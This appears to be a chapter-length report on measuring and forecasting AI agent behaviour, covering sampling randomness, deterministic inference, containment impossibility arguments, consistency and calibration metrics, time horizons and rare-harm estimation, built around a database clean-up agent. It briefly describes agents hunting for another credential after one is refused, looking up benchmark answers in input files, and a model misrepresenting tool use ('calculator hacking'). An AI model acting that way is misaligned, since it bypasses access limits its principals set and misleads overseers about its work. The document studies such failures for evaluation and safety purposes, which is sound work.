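*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much real agents vary. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests judge the result. It combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. Each combination ran every task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. This produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per trajectory, not far from the clean-up agent's 40.

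Researchers often run such a benchmark once and report the share of tasks solved. Across the ten runs of each set-up, that score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where, with one scaffold, the model Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. The spread was never smaller at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature. Temperature 0 also lowered the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold.

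Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals. With the other scaffold and its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. On about 37% of tasks, then, it would succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so the result of one attempt would not reliably predict the next.

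Runs usually diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview with the first scaffold, the median pair of runs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th even at temperature 0.

In one task, Qwen3-32B, set to temperature 0, had to change part of Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

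The study doesn't generally separate the effects of numerical differences in the model's computation from those of changes in the agents' surroundings. In the Django task, however, the two runs diverged before either had called a tool, so no outside system can have caused the difference. Numerical differences are the likely cause.

The tasks all involved coding, and the three models are open-weight and much weaker than the strongest ones now available. Better agents may succeed more consistently. With the first scaffold, Devstral-2, the strongest of the three, had a narrower gap between the share of tasks it would solve at least once in five attempts (76.2%) and the share it would solve every time (49.1%). But early divergence probably affects stronger models too, because it arises from sampling and from the way servers compute, and neither is specific to weaker models.

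### Making a run repeatable

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab proposed a remedy for the rounding problem called batch-invariant computation, in which the processor adds numbers in the same order for a given request, however many other requests are in the batch. The developers had to rewrite three operations that involve long sums: a step that rescales numbers, matrix multiplication, and attention, which lets the model combine information from different parts of its context. According to the forum summary, the same prompt sent 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs with the standard software and one with the rewritten software.

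A fixed order of addition is slower because it rules out using the fastest method for each batch. In one of the company's tests, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version built into SGLang, a program for running models. That version also accepts a seed for each request, so outputs repeat even above temperature 0. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a group of eleven needed repeatable output, all eleven had to use the slower method, and the server produced 56% fewer tokens per second.

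By September 2026, SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, both offered a repeatable mode for everyday use. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of each mode by checking whether the scores stayed identical to the last bit under different working conditions. On one Llama model, three of the four versions passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four produced some mismatches in every category of test, including tests that varied only the batch. The team also built its own system, called Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They produced a computer-checked proof that the same request always gets the same output, under stated assumptions about the compiler and other components.

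Repeatability is useful after an accident. If the shop had logged everything the agent read, along with its settings, an investigator could replay a bad deletion and test which piece of information led to it. The shop can't use repeatability to predict what the agent will do tomorrow, because only identical inputs are guaranteed to produce the same actions, and tomorrow's list of databases will contain different dates. Even a small change in the input can produce a large change in the actions. The only general way to find out what the agent would do with a particular input is to run it on that input.

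The shop could do that on a frozen copy of its systems, record the calls, and have an ordinary script repeat them on the live ones. The shop would then know the sequence in advance, but only because it had replaced the agent with a fixed program. If a colleague started using one of the copies in the meantime, the script would still delete that copy.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that harmful actions are mathematically impossible to predict, whatever engineers do about sampling and rounding. They start from a theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, about properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

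*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the same kind of reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever do harm. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* in a sealed environment, where it can't harm anything, and then deletes the shop's live orders if *P* finishes. The new program does harm exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

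*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that a person cannot predict every decision of an agent more intelligent than they are. If they could, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be just as intelligent as the agent, which contradicts the premise. This seems right for a person working unaided. But someone with a copy of the agent that always gives the same output for the same input could predict a decision by running the copy first, without being as intelligent as the agent. The argument also concerns specific actions, and the outcome may still be predictable. For example, a chess player can be confident of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its next move.

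The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues shows that no single checker can be right about all possible programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, Qin and colleagues proved that Vosti, a system they had designed with the proof in mind, always gives the same output to the same request. They could do this even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves this way. They proved only repeatability, and a system could meet their definition while giving wrong answers. But the same approach can work for a safety property if engineers restrict the system enough.

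Turing's result also depends on programs that can run for any length of time with any amount of memory. The clean-up agent stops after 40 calls, so in principle someone could check every sequence it might produce. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but there are far too many sequences for any computer to check. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model choosing from 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token texts. An agent that can write and run its own programs is closer to the case Turing's result covers, because predicting its effects would include predicting what those programs do.

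A checker can avoid the problem by refusing an action when it can't determine whether the action is harmful. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but not one that blocks some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. Noumi and colleagues put such a check between the model and its tools. Before each call, ordinary code compares the call's target with a list of permitted targets and refuses the call if the target isn't on the list. This doesn't require predicting what the model will propose. If every call has to pass the check and the code identifies targets correctly, no call can reach a forbidden target, even if an attacker has taken full control of the model.

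### Three targets of prediction

"Can anyone predict what the agent will do?" is three questions with different answers. The hardest one for the clean-up agent is which 40 calls it will make in its next task, and in what order. In ordinary practice, nobody can know this beforehand. To find out, the shop would have to control the sampling, the arithmetic, the model version and everything the agent reads, and then run the agent.

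The shop could instead estimate how often different sequences occur, such as the share of tasks in which the agent deletes a copy that someone still needs. It can do this with repeated runs, even when no two are identical. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by the fifth token, yet the agent's ten scores with that scaffold all lay between 28.8% and 32.4%. They calculate that, with the typical spread in their data, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents with 80% probability would take 9 runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference would take 36. Rabanser and colleagues propose measures of how consistent an agent's outcomes and actions are across repeated runs.

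Such an estimate applies to the conditions in which the runs took place. It may stop being accurate when the provider updates the model or an attacker finds new text that works. It is also less reliable for rare events, such as deleting the live orders.

In every possible run, including those nobody has imagined, the agent should take only actions the shop can accept. Engineers can sometimes prove that it will without knowing anything about how the model chooses its actions. For example, if no credential the agent holds or can obtain allows it to delete the live orders, no sequence of calls it makes will delete them.

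That guarantee depends on how well the shop describes *S*. A rule can name the live database, but it cannot identify which old copies an engineer still wants. The shop could therefore be certain that its live orders will survive the agent's next task, but could only estimate the chance that the nightly sales report will be missing its data in the morning.

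## Measuring how predictable an agent is

The shop could begin to estimate that chance by giving the clean-up agent the same task several times on a frozen copy of its systems, resetting it after each run. If the agent deletes only unused copies in four of five runs, but in the other also deletes the copy that feeds the sales report, its success rate is 80%. The shop can also use these runs to check whether the agent takes the same steps each time and whether it can tell which run went wrong.

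### Repeated outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, define outcome consistency for a single task as

*C* = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With four successes in five, *p* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.36. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. An agent's overall score is the average over its tasks. The measure ignores which outcome is the usual one, so a task with one success in five also scores 0.36, and a task that always fails scores 1.

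Five runs tend to make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. A task that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 over many sets of five runs because most sets come out lopsided by chance. The formula in the study's preprint made agents look less consistent than they are. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, explains that the formula gave a 0 to any task without a unanimous result, even one with four successes in five runs. The formula has since been corrected, so consistency figures from before the correction are too low.

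Another measure, pass^*k*, is the probability that *k* runs of a task all succeed. The shop's five runs form ten pairs, and six of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate gives 0.64, but this overestimates pass^2 on average when there are few runs. An agent that always fails has a pass^*k* of 0, so this measure is more useful to anyone who needs the work done.

Pass^k also shows whether failures are spread evenly across tasks. In the study of 60,000 coding runs, DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 with one scaffold was 15.5%. It would have been about 0.5% if every task had had the agent's average success rate of 34.4%, so the agent must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely on others.

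### Repeated actions

When some steps are irreversible, the sequence of an agent's actions matters as well as the outcome. Suppose the clean-up agent's actions are "list, inspect, delete" in one run and "list, delete, inspect" in the next. Rabanser and colleagues compare such runs in two ways.

The first measure compares the mix of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two sets of proportions. Each run is one-third listing, one-third inspecting and one-third deleting, so the distance is 0 and the consistency score is 1. The second measure compares the order of actions using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Here it takes two substitutions. Dividing by the sequence length of 3 gives a normalised distance of 0.67 and a consistency score of 0.33. Only the second measure detects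 that the agent deleted a database before inspecting it.

The sequences here record only the type of each action, so both measures miss a change of target. Deleting a forgotten copy and deleting the live orders would both count as "delete". *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) therefore also compares the arguments, which are the settings the agent supplies with each call. The score for a pair of calls is the number of settings they share divided by the number of distinct settings across both. If two deletions name different databases but both skip the confirmation step, they share one setting out of three and score 0.33. The shop would have to check the database name separately, because that argument determines whether the deletion is harmless.

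Rabanser and colleagues also measure how much the cost and duration of runs vary. If the clean-up agent's tasks average 80 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.25, which their formula converts to a score of e^(−0.25), or 0.78. A low score matters mainly for budgets, although a run that takes far longer than usual may also mean the agent is stuck.

### Knowing when it has failed

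An agent that sometimes fails is easier to manage if it can indicate which results to check. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its success rate. If the agent reports 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and completes six, the gap is 0.3, so the calibration score is 0.7.

Discrimination is the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen success higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5 on average. If the agent gave 90%, 80% and 60% to three successes and 70% to one failure, it ranked two of the three success-failure pairs correctly and scores 0.67.

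The Brier score combines the two by squaring the difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A reported confidence of 90% scores 0.01 if the task succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average score from 1 so that higher is better.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still give no useful warning of its errors. In an example from the Princeton study, agent A reports 70% confidence in every code review, while agent B reports 95% for the reviews it gets right and 30% for those it gets wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, A's calibration score is 1 and B's is only 0.875, even though only B's confidence levels help an engineer decide which reviews to check. The Brier score, scaled here so that higher is better, reflects B's advantage, at 0.97 for B and 0.79 for A.

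The timing of the confidence question also matters. In the Princeton study, each agent reported its confidence after finishing the task. That works for an answer someone will read later, but if a clean-up agent reports low confidence only after deleting a database, the shop can't prevent the deletion. The shop would need to ask for the agent's confidence before each state-changing call, and the study's scores may not apply to confidence reported at that point.

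### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and can change bookings and issue refunds in a simulated database. The team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. In GAIA, the agent answers general questions that require it to browse the web, read files or run code. The study used 165 of these questions.

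Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. In further runs, the team injected faults such as time-outs into 20% of calls, changed the format of data and tool descriptions, and replaced each instruction with paraphrases full of typos and abbreviations. Robustness is accuracy under such a change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.9. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

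Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but reliability rose only a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The tracker's figures, which combine the two benchmarks, show how uneven the progress is:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
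| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Overall reliability rises by 0.16 from the least to the most accurate agent, and most of that comes from the Brier score. Combined consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would score 0.32 if it succeeded 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeded 80% of the time, even though it was no better at telling its successes from its failures. The case that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore stronger than the overall score suggests.

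All 15 agents were more consistent across runs in their mix of actions than in the order they took them. Some of this gap is built into the measures, because runs with the same order must also have the same mix, but not the reverse. The result is still unwelcome for a job like the clean-up agent's, where the agent has to look before it deletes.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. A weak agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing every time, which probably explains the 0.80 in the table's first column. But consistent failure can't fully explain the pattern, since two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 44.2% also repeated the order of their actions more consistently than the most accurate agent (0.75 and 0.76, against 0.63).

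Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. An agent that is always confident becomes better calibrated just by becoming more accurate, which would explain some of this improvement. It would not explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, excluding the least confident answers hardly raised the accuracy of the rest for most models. The most accurate agent in the table is little better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

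Injected faults did little damage, and 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 on that measure. The test may have been mild, because the testing software in the published pseudocode automatically retries a failed call up to three times, so a lasting error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls. Paraphrases caused more trouble, and only two agents scored 0.95 or more. At least one paraphrase also made its question easier. The original GAIA question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a published rewording names France and Paris.

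The same agent can score very differently on different kinds of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The lower figure is probably for GAIA, where consistency was generally lower. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each accounts for almost 4% of the score. The Princeton team tried only one scaffold per benchmark and warns that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether agents had broken safety rules and how badly. The team left those safety scores out of the overall figure because an average can hide a rare disaster.

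The tracker also reports that agents could find the GAIA answers in an input file or on public websites, and that the team had to block these routes for the final version. An agent that looked up the answers would seem both accurate and consistent, and nobody could tell from either score how it had succeeded.

### Same request, different actions

Yagubyan's study examines the tool calls themselves more closely. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each ran 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools, including a calendar, an email account and a contact list, always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs started with the model.

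On average, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 for similarity and the arguments scored 0.69. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clear ones. Yagubyan concludes that writing clearer tasks improves consistency more than switching models. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored highest on both measures, which agrees with the Princeton finding about size.

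Agents with more repeatable tool sequences were also right more often. When the similarity between tool sequences was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. An organisation without an answer key could therefore treat low consistency as a warning sign. However, the correlation is only moderate (0.32), and a hard or vague task may well cause both the varied sequences and the errors.

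Two of Yagubyan's conclusions seem risky for the shop. He finds that 60% of divergences begin in the first two steps and suggests that monitoring those steps is enough. But his hard tasks averaged three calls and his easy ones about two, so the first two steps were most of the run. The clean-up agent makes 40 calls and probably deletes near the end. He also calls variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict failure. This is plausible when a case-insensitive search gets "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, but not when the argument is the name of the database to delete.

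*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found the more worrying kind of variation in agents doing clinical tasks. The study used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents have simulated access to patient records and order tests, medicines and referrals. It ran two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, on 50 tasks, five times at each of two temperatures (0.05 and 0.7), for 1,000 runs in total. It compared the orders the agents issued as well as whether each run passed the benchmark.

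With Llama at the higher temperature, 43 of the 50 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the set of orders differed between runs with identical inputs. In 26 tasks, the agent issued an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, it changed the content of orders, such as a medical code, a recorded value or, in three tasks, a dose. At the lower temperature, orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks, and none of those differences involved clinical content.

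In 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent's orders changed between runs but the benchmark's verdict was "fail" every time. Outcome consistency would give each of these tasks a perfect 1. A hospital that saw only the scores would know that the agent was wrong, but not that it was wrong in different ways. For example, the agent sent some orders to an address that the record server would have rejected. The benchmark doesn't carry out orders, and it returned a success message for these.

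These results come from two small models that failed most of the tasks, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that the rates apply to other models. In no task did an agent pass every run while varying what it ordered. The study therefore shows that weak agents are inconsistent in how they fail, which is less alarming than finding that good agents act inconsistently even when they succeed. The shop could easily use the same method by comparing the list of databases deleted in each run instead of the pass/fail verdicts.

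They also warn about comparing studies that use different numbers of runs. The share of tasks that diverge at least once can only grow with more runs, so a figure from ten runs will look worse than one from five. They recommend reporting how often two runs disagree, which doesn't increase in this way. For Llama, that rate rose from 0.33 at the lower temperature to 0.78 at the higher one.

### Success on longer tasks

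All these scores depend on how hard the tasks are, which can be roughly measured by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses this measure to summarise an agent in a single number, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

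An agent with a 50% success rate at its horizon can still be consistent on most individual tasks of about that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For delegated work, the lengths at which an agent succeeds 80% or 99% of the time matter more. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. This is a constant hazard rate, and it gives

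*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *P* is the success rate on a task of length *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Each additional *T*₅₀ halves the chance of success. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives *t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, doesn't fit a constant hazard. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, so the ratio is at most 0.19. With a constant hazard, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of more than 5 hours. This is weak evidence by itself, because METR estimates both horizons from the same fitted curve and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. As of August 2026, METR had added no newer model to the page, and it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon.

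Ord had already changed his mind on broader evidence. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It adds one number, *k*:

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. If *k* is below 1, the chance of failing is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, generally around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A mixture of tasks could produce this pattern even if the hazard were constant within each one. The agent would fail early on the tasks it can't do, so the tasks still in progress would increasingly be ones it can do. GPT-5's split into thirds also supports this.

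For an agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, the two curves give very different answers:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Longest task, falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

On a task that would take an engineer an hour, the constant-hazard curve predicts that the clean-up agent will succeed 96% of the time, and the falling-hazard curve predicts 88%. Over 500 such tasks a month, that means about 21 failures under the first curve and about 62 under the second. Neither curve shows how many of those failures would do damage.

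The data don't establish which curve to use at high success rates. According to Ord, the type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the true 99% horizon to follow a trend similar to those of the 50% and 80% horizons.

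Even the 50% figure depends on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. There are also few long tasks, although METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The shop can use a time horizon to choose between models, but it would need to run the agent on its own databases to learn how often the agent fails there.

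### Capability and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't yet concentrate on capability and let reliability follow, because current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. They accept that an agent that succeeded every time would be reliable, since its outcomes would be perfectly consistent and it could report 100% confidence and always be right.

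Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate, but one always fails on the same fifth of its tasks, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. The first has an outcome consistency of 1 and a pass^5 of 0.8, and its owner can identify the tasks it fails and give them to a person. The second has an outcome consistency of 0.36 and a pass^5 of 0.33, and its owner can't do the same because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

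The four most accurate agents in the tracker are also the four most reliable, which gives the objection some support. The expectation that benchmarks will keep getting harder doesn't help the shop much, because its own clean-up task stays the same. An agent might well become almost perfect at that task, but accuracy on a benchmark would not establish this, and the shop would still need to know how the agent behaves when it fails.

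*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence may stop being valid when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet meet this standard for agents in general, which may encounter any web page or request, and offer their measures as a first step. The standard is more realistic for an agent with a narrow job. The shop could define failure as deleting any copy in use, limit the claim to one account and one model version, and repeat its tests after each change.

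### Consistent harm

If the clean-up agent misread the date of last use in the same way every time, it would delete the copy that the nightly sales report uses in all five test runs, with the same calls in the same order. Its outcomes and actions would both score 1 for consistency. If the test counted the task as complete once four old copies were gone, the agent would also seem accurate, and its high confidence would seem justified. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. This example shows that an agent can also score well and still do harm because it has a fact wrong.

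Robustness can mislead in a similar way. An agent that stops when a system refuses its credential fails the task and loses accuracy. One that searches the machine for another credential may finish the task and keep its score, although its principal would much rather it had stopped. Robustness is useful for measuring how an agent handles time-outs and reworded requests, but testers have to exclude deliberate obstacles.

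Consistency makes harm easier to find. If the agent deletes the sales copy every time, a single test run will reveal it, as long as someone checks the report afterwards. If the agent deletes it in one run out of five, five test runs will miss the problem about a third of the time.

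## Estimating how often an agent will do harm

Five test runs will usually miss a fault that appears once in a thousand tasks. Suppose the shop tests the clean-up agent on 1,000 different tasks, and it never deletes a database that anyone needs. The agent may still delete a needed database later, and the shop wants to know how often to expect that.

### What a clean record shows

If each task has the same chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of *n* harmless tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

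*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a series of *n* tests would come out clean less than one time in twenty.

If an agent completes 1,000 tests without a harmful deletion, the upper bound on its rate of harmful deletions is 0.3% per task. At 500 tasks a month, the agent could still make up to 1.5 harmful deletions a month on average, with up to a 78% chance of at least one (1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰).

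The true rate may also be far lower. To get a best guess rather than a bound, statisticians often use Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a failure to the count and one test to the total. Here it gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05% per task, which would mean one harmful deletion every four months.

More tests would lower the bound, but slowly. To show that the agent does harm less than once in ten years, or 60,000 tasks, the shop would need about 180,000 harm-free tests. One agent would take 167 days to run them at 80 seconds each. Many agents could run the tests in parallel, but someone would still have to check that every deletion was harmless.

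### Replaying past conversations

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests resemble real work. The easiest source of realistic tests is work that users have already requested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method based on this idea, called deployment simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. It has five steps:

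1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in place of the old one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a separate model, with fixed instructions, count how often each known kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
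5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the two rates.

The team tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about using a tool. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. According to OpenAI, the largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

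The simulation was better than OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing test in 7 of 13 (54%). This comparison is slightly unfair to the existing test, because three of its six misses were for extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt. The test therefore gave no direction, and the team counted it as wrong. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7 of 10. When small changes are included, the scores are 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the existing test.

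Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one takes much less work than running the simulation, and this forecast was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of 20 categories but no better overall on the team's chosen statistical measure. It was closer on 8 of the 11 categories in which the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can tell beforehand which they will be. OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the paper explains that the team revised them after the model's release, before looking at the outcomes.

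OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common to be detected, at about 1 in 35,000, because the team assumed that its search would reliably notice only something that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. The accuracy of the model that counts cases also limits the method. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies would be hidden among about a hundred false alarms.

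The shop has much less history to replay. A year of clean-up work is 6,000 tasks, and if a new model completed them all without harm, the upper bound would be 0.05% per task, or one harmful deletion every four months. Replaying old tasks makes the tests more realistic, but the 3/*n* rule still applies.

People without access to a company's records can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates still give a rough idea of which problems are common.

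### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay because the new model's tool calls need results. Results from the original run may not fit, for example if the new model opens a different file. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 runs by coding agents that OpenAI employees had used.

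To measure realism, they showed a judge, built on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated ending to the same run and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real use. These results show that the simulator was realistic for a model whose real behaviour was already known. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, and a different judge might have identified more of the simulated endings.

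The shop can avoid most of this difficulty by running the agent on a frozen copy of its databases. It would need a simulator only for things it can't copy, such as an outside company's service.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A simple count of failures ignores tests that ended harmlessly but came close to ending badly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures across many more queries than they test. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly look safe in a single test, but it is more dangerous than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

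They then look only at the most dangerous queries, because these account for much of the risk. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top end of many distributions has a simple shape. If *p* is a query's elicitation probability, its score is

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

and for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above *ψ* should fall roughly along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

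For the clean-up agent, a query would be a task. In this invented example, two measured values stand in for the ten that the method uses:

| Share of tasks at least this dangerous | Chance of harm each time the agent does the task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Between the measured rows, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold step. The shop would get through 10,000 tasks in 20 months, so it should expect to meet a task with about a 0.56% chance of harm in that time. To find the chance of at least one harmful event in *n* tasks, Jones and colleagues combine the individual chances:

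*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

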